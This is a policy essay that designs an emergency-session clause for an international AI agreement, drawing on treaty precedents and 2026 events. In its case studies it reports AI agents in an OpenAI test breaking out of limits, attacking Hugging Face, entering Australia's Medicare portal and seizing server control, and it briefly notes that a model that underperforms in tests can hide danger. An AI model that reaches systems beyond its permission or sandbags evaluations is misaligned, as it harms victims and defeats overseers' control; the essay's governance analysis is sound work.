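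Self-reporting can sometimes work, since OpenAI made its declarations even though they could bring restrictions and criticism. Anthropic's case shows what can happen close to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

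The public report did not show how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

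Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would report on where it stood against its own safety policy.

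His concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but a treaty trigger would be unworkable if the company alone decided what others could see. A small panel could instead examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its finding. The agreement should define the threshold in its own text, because if it referred to each company's policy, a company could move the trigger by rewriting that policy. A developer should have to report when its uncertainty range includes the threshold, even if its central estimate is lower. Anthropic's estimate would have met that test in August.

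### Levels and jumps

A level trigger applies when a measure passes a fixed value. A jump trigger applies when a result is further above the trend in earlier results than ordinary variation would explain. A steady rise can therefore pass any fixed value without setting off a jump trigger.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, provides a good test. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, found that record scores had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. The rise between the two models works out at about 15 points a year.

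Epoch AI also calculates the range in which the next record should fall with 90% probability. In the table, any score above that range counts as a jump, and a score of 160 is an example of a level trigger.

| Model | Release | Score | Top of the expected range | Does a jump trigger apply? | Is the score above 160? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 139.2, on the trend for earlier models | Yes | No |
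| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 164.8 | No | Yes, for the first time |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 170.8 | No | Yes |

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Before it, scores had risen by only 6 points a year, so a jump trigger could have alerted governments to the new method more than a year before any model reached 160. By 2026 fast progress had become the trend, so a jump trigger would not have gone off as the record passed 160. To count as a jump, a model released in mid-November 2026 would have needed a score above 174, about five months ahead of the trend.

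The comparison relies on hindsight. Epoch AI fitted the older trend to results up to February 2025, after o1's release, and the newer trend to data that included GPT-5.5 Pro. Astra is a fairer test because it was released after the data ended on 1 September.

Evaluators sometimes treat a result that fits the trend as reassuring. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because its time horizon was in line with earlier progress. This is sensible when the previous model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable. But enough small improvements can add up to a dangerous level of capability, so a treaty with only a jump trigger might never lead to an extraordinary session.

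Whether a jump trigger is met also depends on which models are in the data. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady trend, apart from one step, while its unreleased models showed an acceleration. Governments would therefore need results for internal models, which developers do not routinely publish.

The choice of index can also change whether a jump meets the trigger. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first found that Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on its own index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra a lead of six points. Even on Epoch AI's index, the 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 158.7 to 164.4, so it was uncertain whether the model had passed 160.

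A general index is also a poor measure of any particular danger. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard for an employee when Epoch AI tested them on its own everyday work.

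A level trigger tied to a specific dangerous task is therefore better for calling a session. After a jump on a general index, the agreement could instead require the developer to give evaluators access to the model within a few days, so they can find out whether it has also become more dangerous.

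## False alarms, suppressed alarms and political misuse

Even with well-chosen triggers, an agreement will produce some false alarms and miss some real emergencies. Some of these failures are honest mistakes, while others serve the interests of the government or company responsible. Drafters have to tell honest mistakes from self-serving failures because the remedies differ.

### Four ways a clause can fail

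| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest false alarm | The caller sincerely believes there is an emergency, but is wrong | The caller shares its evidence and drops the matter once others have explained it |
| Political call | The caller wants publicity, or pressure on a rival | The caller repeats claims that other bodies have already heard, and rejects every answer |
| Suppressed alarm | Someone hides a real event so that nobody calls a session | The facts come out through a victim, a journalist or a leak, and records show that someone knew earlier |
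| Overload | Governments receive so many calls that they stop responding properly | Attendance falls, delegations become more junior, and nobody carries out the decisions |

Honest false alarms are unavoidable when instruments or tests give ambiguous results. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) calls on governments to cooperate in clearing up one kind, in which monitoring data from a large chemical explosion are mistaken for signs of a nuclear test.

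A politically motivated request for a session is harder to identify, because a government can exaggerate a concern it really holds. What the government does afterwards is often better evidence of its motives than the request itself.

Suppressed alarms are the hardest to detect. Governments may stay silent for fear of travel bans, developers for fear of lawsuits, and the head of a secretariat for fear of being dismissed, as José Bustani was. If a model underperforms in tests, even its developer may miss a danger. Ten years without an extraordinary session under an agreement could mean that there were no emergencies or that people learned not to report them.

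Overload usually follows from the other failures. After sending ministers to several pointless sessions, a government may send a junior diplomat to an important one.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose the secretariat of an AI agreement receives 40 signals a year, such as incident reports and test results, and two of them indicate real emergencies. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI.

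If an expert panel checks 40 signals a year, two of them real emergencies, and recognises 90% of real emergencies, it passes 1.8 of them on average. If it also wrongly passes 10% of the 38 harmless signals, it adds 3.8 false alarms. The parties then receive 5.6 alarms a year, of which only 32% are real. Most alarms are false, even though the panel judges 90% of signals correctly, because harmless signals far outnumber real emergencies.

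A second, independent check could detect 80% of real emergencies and wrongly pass 10% of harmless signals. The parties can require a signal to pass both checks, or let either check start a session.

| Rule for calling a session | Alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Missed emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5.6 | 3.8 | 32% | 0.2 |
| Both checks must pass the signal | 1.82 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.56 |
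| Either check may pass the signal | 9.18 | 7.22 | 21% | 0.04 |

Requiring both checks makes the alarms much more credible. With one check, there is a 31% chance that any three alarms in a row are all false, compared with less than 1% when both must agree. But the parties would miss an emergency about every 21 months instead of every five years.

Requiring both checks instead of one avoids 3.42 false alarms a year but adds 0.36 missed emergencies, a ratio of 9.5 to 1. The second check is therefore worth having only if a missed emergency does less than 9.5 times the harm of a false alarm, and counting the time the check takes would lower that threshold. By the same method, letting either check start a session is better than relying on one check if a missed emergency is more than about 21 times as harmful as a false alarm.

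If the session can only discuss, a false alarm wastes perhaps some travel and a few days. Missing the theft of a dangerous model could easily do more than 21 times as much harm, which favours letting either check start a discussion. If the session can order a company to stop work, a false alarm does far more harm, and requiring both checks makes better sense. An agreement could use the same two checks for discussions and for stop-work orders.

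These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If both panels read the same misleading report from a developer, the second will tend to repeat the first's mistakes, and the gain in accuracy could disappear. The second panel should have its own source of evidence, such as the victim's records or a separate test.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common emergencies are. If eight of the 40 signals were real, the same single check would produce 10.4 alarms, 69% of them real. The parties should therefore review the rule after a few years, when they have their own data.

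### Human Rights Council sessions and the charge of bias

A member of the United Nations Human Rights Council can obtain a special session with the support of a third of the Council, or 16 of its 47 elected states. Critics have long argued that governments use this right selectively, above all against Israel.

UN Watch's *UN rights council calls 9th urgent session on Israel* (2021) counts 30 special sessions of the UN Human Rights Council from its creation in 2006 to May 2021. Of the 24 that criticised particular countries, nine concerned Israel. UN Watch is a campaign group that accuses the Council of bias, but its count is easy to check. The group attributes the nine sessions to Arab states and says the Palestine Liberation Organization and Pakistan, acting for Muslim states, called the one in May 2021.

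The subjects then changed. The Norwegian government's list, *Special Sessions of the Human Rights Council*, shows that sessions 32 to 37 concerned Sudan (twice), Ethiopia, Ukraine, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 38th was about atrocities in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and an emergency session in January 2026 dealt with Iran again.

Researchers agree that Israel has received a great deal of attention, but differ over how far the Council has improved:

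- Freedman (2014), in *The United Nations Human Rights Council*, found that bias and selectivity remained "endemic" in the Council's first six years, as they had been in the Commission on Human Rights that it replaced.
- Brookings (2016) found a significant increase in country-specific resolutions, inquiries and special sessions. Israel and the Palestinian territories still dominated, but states had begun to take stronger action on other countries.
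- *Bias at the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2018), in an Israeli journal, compared the severity of the cases that the Council examined with those it did not. It found a longstanding political bias, particularly against Israel.

The 2018 comparison uses the best method of the three, because a simple count cannot show whether a country received too many sessions or had more emergencies. Its result still depends on how the researchers measured severity. Bias in choosing subjects also does not mean that the sessions on Israel were false alarms. A session can concern real abuses while the countries that call it ignore worse ones elsewhere, and the main harm is then the failure to hold sessions on those worse abuses.

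The Conversation's *How rights violators keep the UN Human Rights Council focused on Israel* attributes the Council's disproportionate focus to governments with poor human rights records of their own. Requiring one third of members to support a request for a session cannot prevent this kind of imbalance if a bloc holds that many seats. The parties to an AI agreement could at least make any imbalance visible by publishing a comparison, every two or three years, of the incidents that led to sessions with those that did not.

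The Council has used recent sessions to start and extend investigations. It ordered an urgent inquiry into El Fasher without a vote, according to TRT World's *UN rights body orders urgent inquiry into violations in Sudan's Al Fasher*. But the session came too late to protect the city's people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told members that the atrocities had been "foreseen and preventable". In January 2026 the Council extended its investigation of Iran by 25 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda.

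The Council also shows signs of overload. In February 2025 it voted for a commission of inquiry on eastern Congo, which the Congolese authorities had requested. A year later the commission had not started work because the UN lacked cash, according to Swissinfo's *Twenty years after its creation, the Human Rights Council is under pressure* (2026). The growing number of resolutions had lengthened the Council's regular sessions, and the shortage of money then forced it to cut one from six weeks to five and a half. Late payments and budget cuts explain more of this than special sessions do, but a government that has to wait a year for investigators after winning an emergency vote has less reason to call another session.

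### Two complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

Any party to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, can call a formal consultative meeting about a suspected violation. States have done so twice, and neither meeting settled the dispute. The treaty has no inspectors to establish the facts.

Cuba called the first meeting in 1997, after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest over the island from an aircraft. The United States denied it. The meeting led to a procedural report and a substantive report, but only the procedural one is public, according to Think Global Health.

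Russia called the second meeting in 2022, claiming that laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had helped to fund were part of a weapons programme. Ukraine and the United States denied this.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 18 March and 13 May | Russia raises the claims in the UN Security Council |
| 29 June | Russia requests a consultative meeting |
| 27 July | Governments meet informally to agree on arrangements |
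| Late August | The formal meeting opens |
| 5 to 9 September | Delegations hold eight closed meetings and end without agreement |
| October | Russia lodges a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, the first state to do so |

The process took 72 days from the request to the last meeting. *Biological weapon allegations*, by Lentzos, reports that Security Council members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and voted against its proposal for an investigation. The dates of the request and the Security Council meetings come from Quinn (2022), *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*, and the July date comes from UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office.

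Russia appears to have called the meeting for political reasons. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces its claims to a disinformation campaign about ten years old, which Russia escalated after invading Ukraine. Russia took the claims to the Security Council three times before it requested the meeting, and again when the meeting ended.

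The meeting still had some value. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States and Ukraine gave detailed replies in front of 89 parties. A US government statement, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), claimed that the American delegation had exposed Russia's tactics. That is one side's view, but outsiders can judge for themselves by reading the working papers that governments submitted, which are all online and listed in the final report of the Biological Weapons Convention Formal Consultative Meeting (2022). Publishing the papers made the 2022 meeting more useful than the one in 1997, although the discussions were closed.

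Think Global Health warns that Russia's use of the procedure could discredit it. That is a real danger, but refusing the meeting would not have silenced Russia, which could speak in the Security Council at any time. The lack of any way to test the claims probably does more damage. A state with a genuine complaint can expect the same result as one with an invented complaint, so it has little reason to use the procedure. An AI agreement would avoid this if an expert panel examined the evidence before or during the session and published a finding.

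### Filters on inspections

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it, but an inspection under the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs the approval of that treaty's 51-member Executive Council.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | 30 of 51 to start it |
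| Time limit for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection go ahead | Helps to block it |
| Evidence required | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring network, a state's own technical means such as satellites, or both |
| Possible penalty for abuse | Some of the cost of the inspection | Cost of preparations; temporary loss of the right to request inspections or to sit on the Council |

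The chemical weapons rule protects better against suppressed alarms than the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. The suspected state's friends would need 31 votes within half a day to stop a chemical weapons inspection, while 22 members can block a test-ban inspection by not voting for it. But the test-ban treaty's longer deadline gives the suspected state up to 72 hours to explain the event. Inspectors must still arrive within six days of the request if the Council approves it.

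The Council must vote to start a nuclear test inspection, but once under way, the inspection continues unless the Council votes to end it. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and ending the inspection then takes the votes of 26 members, a majority of the whole Council, within 72 hours. An AI agreement could similarly make intrusive measures fairly hard to start, but also hard for a suspect's allies to stop once inspectors have found something.

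The requesting state faces a possible penalty only if the Council rejects its request, or ends the inspection, because the request was frivolous or abusive. Even then, the Council may decide against a penalty. Losing a vote is therefore not enough to expose a state to one. The rules protect a state that made an honest mistake, but it has to trust a political body to recognise that the mistake was honest.

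Nobody has tested either set of rules on a real request. No state had asked for a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until every state on a fixed list has ratified it, and some have not.

The lack of challenge inspections does not show that the safeguards prevented abuse, since states have preferred ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. Governments may have avoided challenge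 inspections because requesting one amounts to a public accusation, or because they could be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

A procedure that nobody uses can also become harder to use. By May 2025, 51 parties had still not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter their countries, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore regularly rehearse emergency sessions, even if they have no reason to call one.

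### Remedies for an AI agreement

An evidence requirement is the simplest protection against politically motivated calls for a session. The agreement could ask the caller for at least one item from a short list, such as system logs, an evaluator's test report or records from the affected network. However, some states can collect evidence far better than others. Negotiators of the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty raised this objection to the use of national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. The objection applies even more strongly to AI, since the developer usually holds the best records. The requirement should therefore be light for calls that seek only a discussion, and the secretariat should help callers meet it, as the Director-General must under the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

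A request for clarification before the session could also resolve some honest false alarms. The Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives a state 48 hours to answer such a request, and urges governments to try this step before asking for an inspection. Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that this procedure had received far less attention than the treaty's monitoring and inspections. A stolen AI model can spread in 48 hours, so the parties to an AI agreement should be able to prepare the session while they wait for the answer.

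Two independent routes to a session protect best against suppressed alarms. States could use one, and an expert panel or the secretariat could use the other. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) shows the problem with a single route. It expresses great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks, but the secretariat cannot start an investigation unless states ask for one. A second route does bring more false alarms. In the example above, letting either check start a session raises the number from 3.8 to 7.22 a year. That rate is tolerable for a short video meeting but not for a plenary of ministers.

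No-fault reporting means that a developer or government faces no penalties under the agreement for an incident it reports promptly and honestly. This would make people less likely to hide incidents, but it could shelter a careless company. The protection should therefore cover only the reported facts, leave victims free to sue, and end if the company conceals anything or ignores the same fault again. No-fault reporting would probably also bring in many harmless reports. If the 38 harmless signals in the example doubled, the single check would let through 7.6 false alarms a year. As with near misses, most reports should not lead to a session.

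If emergency measures expire automatically, a false alarm does less damage and there is less to gain from calling a session for political reasons. But a developer can wait for a measure to lapse, and opponents get another chance to defeat it at each renewal. A short first period, followed by a longer one if experts confirm the danger, would reduce both problems.

Publishing the reasons for refusing a session makes it harder for officials to suppress a real warning and lets reviewers compare refused requests with accepted ones. But a detailed explanation could reveal secrets or warn a suspect, and officials who expect criticism may write reasons too vague to be useful. The agreement could require officials to publish which condition the request failed to meet and to give the evidence to the parties in confidence.

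Making the caller pay for an unnecessary session is the least attractive remedy. A penalty deters honest callers more than political ones, because honest callers are often unsure whether the emergency is real. With one check in the example, 68% of alarms are false, so a government that acts on an alarm in good faith would usually face the bill. If this led governments to hold back one real signal in five, missed emergencies would rise from 0.2 to 0.56 a year, the same increase as from requiring a second check, and the penalty might not reduce political calls. A small state might decide that it could not afford the risk, while the cost of a conference would hardly have deterred Russia in 2022.

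Without any penalty, a government could fabricate evidence repeatedly. A narrow penalty would deal with this. A state could lose the right to call a session alone for a year or two if a large majority found, after hearing its case, that it had knowingly submitted false evidence. It could still obtain a session with the support of a few other governments, so it could raise a genuine emergency on its territory.

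## A convening clause for an AI agreement, drafted and tested on the events of 2026

Suppose 40 states, including the United States and China, have agreed on rules for frontier AI and want a clause on extraordinary sessions. The model clause below is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It provides for three levels of meeting. Any party can call one of these levels alone, but a meeting at that level cannot bind anyone.

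### The model clause

1. **Technical consultation.** The secretariat shall hold a consultation open to all parties within 48 hours after any party requests one in writing, and may hold one on its own initiative. A request shall contain at least one item of evidence but need not name the AI system or its developer. The consultation may ask any party for information, including the planned release date of a model. It may not take decisions.
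2. **Certification.** Any party, developer or accredited evaluator, or the secretariat, may refer an event to a panel of five independent experts. Within three days, the panel shall decide by at least three votes whether a trigger listed in Annex A has probably occurred, and shall publish brief reasons.
3. **Governing board.** The board of 15 parties shall meet within seven days after the panel certifies a trigger. By ten votes, it may adopt interim measures listed in Annex B, which bind all parties immediately and expire after 45 days. It may end them earlier by eight votes.
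4. **Plenary.** The plenary shall meet within 30 days after the secretariat receives the fourteenth party's request, and shall consider only the matter named in the requests. If at least 21 parties are present, it may adopt, extend, change or end measures listed in Annex B by two thirds of those voting for or against. Its measures expire after 180 days unless it renews them.
5. **Misuse.** A party that repeats a request on the same facts shall add new evidence. If the plenary finds, after a hearing and by the same majority, that a party knowingly submitted false evidence, that party may not request a consultation alone for one year. It may still do so jointly with two other parties.
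6. **Contact points.** Each party shall name an office that answers urgent messages at all hours.

Annex A would list four triggers:

- an AI system evades its developer's limits, in tests or in use, and reaches a network it has no permission to enter
- someone steals the weights of a frontier model
- a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model completes a listed dangerous task, or its developer cannot rule out that it has reached a listed capability threshold

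The first three follow the immediate trigger that Gomez and colleagues proposed for AI incidents. Under Annex B, the board or the plenary could require governments to make developers preserve records, share technical details with victims, admit outside evaluators, suspend a test or postpone a release. States would ratify this list of measures with the agreement.

The plenary does not need the panel's finding, so if the panel's experts wrongly dismiss a warning, 14 governments can still bring it to a meeting with power to act.

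| Number | Reason |
|---|---|
| 48 hours for a consultation | The Vienna Document sets the same limit for a full meeting |
| One item of evidence | A victim may have little more than its own logs |
| Five experts, three votes | An odd number avoids a tie |
| Three days for the panel | It has to establish only whether a trigger probably occurred, not who is to blame |
| 15 board seats | The board is small enough to meet quickly but has room for states without large AI companies |
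| Seven days for the board | The IAEA's Board met within two to six days in recent crises |
| Ten board votes | Two thirds of the seats, so the United States and China cannot block a measure without four others |
| 45 days for interim measures | 15 days to collect requests and 30 to hold the plenary |
| Eight board votes to end a measure | Ending a mistaken measure should be easier than starting one |
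| 14 requests | The smallest number that makes a third of 40 |
| 30 days for the plenary | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the same |
| 21 parties present | A majority must attend before the plenary can bind everyone |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Abstentions cannot defeat a measure |
| 180 days for plenary measures | The parties have to review the evidence at least twice a year |
| One year's loss of the right to call alone | It covers one annual cycle of meetings |
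| Two supporting parties | A penalised state can still raise a real emergency |

### Hugging Face: when someone could have certified a trigger

An outside panel could have certified a trigger on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The panel would not have needed to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face could have reported the attack confidentially slightly earlier, since it must have detected the attack by 14 July. The company had contained the attack by the time of its announcement, as The Record reported, and had ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

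People inside OpenAI had evidence much sooner. Around 26 May, one team saw agents using the internet without permission, which would meet the first trigger if the panel read that trigger literally. Stronger evidence came on 27 June, when OpenAI received an alert about agents scanning its research network, according to its technical report on the incident. Responders traced the scans to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

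The table shows the latest dates the clause would allow, assuming that whoever reports the event also requests a consultation and refers the event to the panel the same day. A company would need its government or the secretariat to request the consultation.

| Report to the secretariat | Consultation by | Panel's finding by | Board meeting by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, the day of the alert | 29 June | 30 June | 7 July |
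| 2 July, five days after the alert | 4 July | 5 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over the server | 7 July | 8 July | 15 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face's announcement | 18 July | 19 July | 26 July |

The break-in began on 11 July. The board would have been guaranteed to meet before then only if OpenAI had reported by 30 June, within three days of the alert. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. If the board had met by that day, it could have required the United States to keep the tests suspended. If OpenAI had taken five days to report, the board might not have met until the middle of the attack, but the consultation would still have taken place a week before the attack began.

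A panel probably would not have certified a trigger in June, when OpenAI's own responders saw no reason to stop the test. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Even after the public announcement, a consultation could have saved a day or two. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. If a consultation on 18 July had led developers to compare such traces, OpenAI might have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a group of servers in its own network.

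By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, so a board meeting on 26 July would have had little left to stop. The board could still have required a wider outside inquiry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period left out the warning signs in May and June.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days before release

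OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The announcement would have met the fourth trigger in Annex A.

Even if all 14 requests had arrived on 7 August, a plenary that used its full 30 days would have met on 6 September, three days after the rollout began. The consultation would have happened by 9 August, and the board would have met by 17 August, which was 17 days before the rollout.

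The board could have postponed the release until outside evaluators had tested the model. A measure adopted on 17 August would have lasted until 1 October, long enough for a plenary to review it. But a delay might not have won ten votes, because OpenAI was already taking precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it planned tests with government agencies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also opposed limiting powerful models to "a chosen few". Some governments would probably have agreed with him, while others would have wanted to see the test results first.

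The wording of the trigger matters more here than the speed of the board. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the clause had required this firmer finding, the board's deadline would have been 11 September, eight days after the rollout began. OpenAI also declined to give a release date on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so governments would not have known that the rollout was two days away. The model clause therefore lets a consultation ask for the planned date.

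### Medicare: a clause that nobody could use

The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). No government could request a meeting because none knew about the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing its agents' training after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

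Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next steps from documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach.
- On 10 September, the company emailed an Australian government address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
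- The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

If Australia had requested a consultation and gone to the panel on 15 September, the parties would have met by 17 September and the board would have met by 25 September, more than three months after the breach. They could have looked for other victims of the same agent, but they could not have prevented the access or preserved records already deleted.

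The agreement would need a separate article requiring developers to search their test records for unauthorised access and report what they find directly to the affected state. Under a five-day reporting limit starting on 12 August, Australia would have known by 17 August, 24 days before the email. Only regular searches could have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A 24-hour contact point would probably have avoided much of the later delay within the Australian government.

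The agreement can draw on little existing law. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the accord on superintelligence that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require reports to regulators or set a deadline.

The European Union imposes a reporting duty, but outsiders cannot easily check compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. The secretariat of an AI agreement should therefore record when each report arrives and tell the parties.

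OpenAI may not resist such rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

### A disputed benchmark as a false alarm

On 3 September, ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on its set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Suppose a government had taken the higher score as proof of a dangerous leap and asked for an urgent meeting that day. At a consultation by 5 September, the testers could have explained that the difference came from the software connecting the model to the games.

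If the government had also gone to the panel, then by 6 September the experts would have refused to certify a trigger, because the games are not in Annex A. The false alarm would have taken one video call and at most three days of the experts' time.

However, Astra had met the capability trigger on other evidence almost four weeks earlier, so the government would have had good reason to worry about the model even though it misread the score. The panel should state in its reasons that it has rejected only the benchmark as evidence, so that nobody takes the refusal as a finding that the model is safe.

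The table combines the results for all four cases.

| Case | Trigger | Certifier | Latest day to convene | What could be decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Announcement of an AI agent's attack, 16 July | Panel, by 19 July | Consultation 18 July; board 26 July | Consultation: requests for network records. Board: preservation of evidence and a wider inquiry |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level, 7 August | Panel, by 10 August | Consultation 9 August; board 17 August | Board: outside tests or a later release |
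| Medicare access | Australia confirms the flaw, 15 September | Panel, by 18 September | Consultation 17 September; board 25 September | Board: preservation of remaining records and help for other victims |
| Disputed benchmark | A 99.9% score, 3 September | Panel refuses, by 6 September | Consultation 5 September; no board meeting | Nothing binding; testers explain the scores |

### An agreement between two governments

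The United States and China could use a similar clause on their own. They could meet faster than 40 states could, and each would have to share secrets with only one other government. Karson and Koh recommend a channel of this kind in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It would be voluntary, limited to communication, and run by civilian agencies. Officials would use it routinely so that it would work in an emergency.

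The higher levels of the clause would lose most of their value because each government would have a veto on the board, and an expert panel with equal numbers from each side could tie. Australia would have no right to call anyone about Medicare.

Either government might also fail to answer. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, the same amount of time the model clause allows for convening a consultation of 40 states.

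Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. But if an unknown AI agent attacks a country's power grid, the government may not know whether another state sent the agent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. The terms should therefore allow a first message before anyone has established who was responsible.

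### A higher threshold or an automatic meeting

Raising the plenary threshold from 14 to 27 would ensure that every session had enough supporters to win a vote if they all attended and stayed united. It would probably have made no difference in the four cases, because the plenary was too slow even at 14. But the board's interim measures end after 45 days unless a plenary extends them, so with a threshold of 27, 14 governments could defeat a measure by refusing to request a session, compared with 27 governments under the model clause.

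If 27 of the 40 states formed a bloc, the drafter might lower the threshold to 13 so that the other 13 states could call a plenary on their own.

The clause could also be changed to convene the board automatically, without the panel's finding. This would save up to three days, so the board would have met on Astra by 14 August. It would also mean that the experts could not prevent a meeting by misjudging the evidence. But in the earlier example of 40 signals a year, the board would meet 40 times, compared with about six if one panel checked the signals first. Developers would also have a reason to avoid phrases such as "cannot rule out" if those words alone triggered a meeting.

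As a compromise, the board would convene automatically only after a developer's own declaration or a confirmed theft of model weights. The board could begin discussions while the panel worked but would still need the panel's finding before adopting a binding measure.

### When a major AI power refuses to attend

Either leading power could refuse to attend. VOA reported that Trump opposes international regulation of AI, and Karson and Koh note that China did not use the defence link during the 2023 balloon incident.

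The model clause would still let the others meet and vote. If the United States and China each had a board seat and both stayed away, the 13 remaining members could pass a measure, which takes ten votes. But an absent government might refuse to enforce it.

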